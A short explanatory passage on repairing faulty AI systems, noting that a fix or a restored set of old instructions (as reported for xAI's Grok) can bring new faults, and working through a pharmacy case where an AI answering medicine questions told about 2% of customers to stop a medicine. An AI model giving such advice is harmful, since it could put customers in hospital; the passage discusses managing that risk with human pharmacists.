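The repair may also introduce a new fault. Slides by Carnegie Mellon University (2026) include incident response among the points where AI systems can go wrong. Even restoring old instructions carries this risk, as xAI found when a code update brought back outdated ones for Grok.

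The pharmacy should decide before the watch begins how it will respond to a harmful answer. At the old system's measured rate of 2%, about 60 of 3,000 answers would tell someone to stop a medicine. Just one such answer after the repair would be a large improvement, but it could still put a customer in hospital. If the pharmacy won't accept that risk, it should keep sending these questions to a pharmacist.
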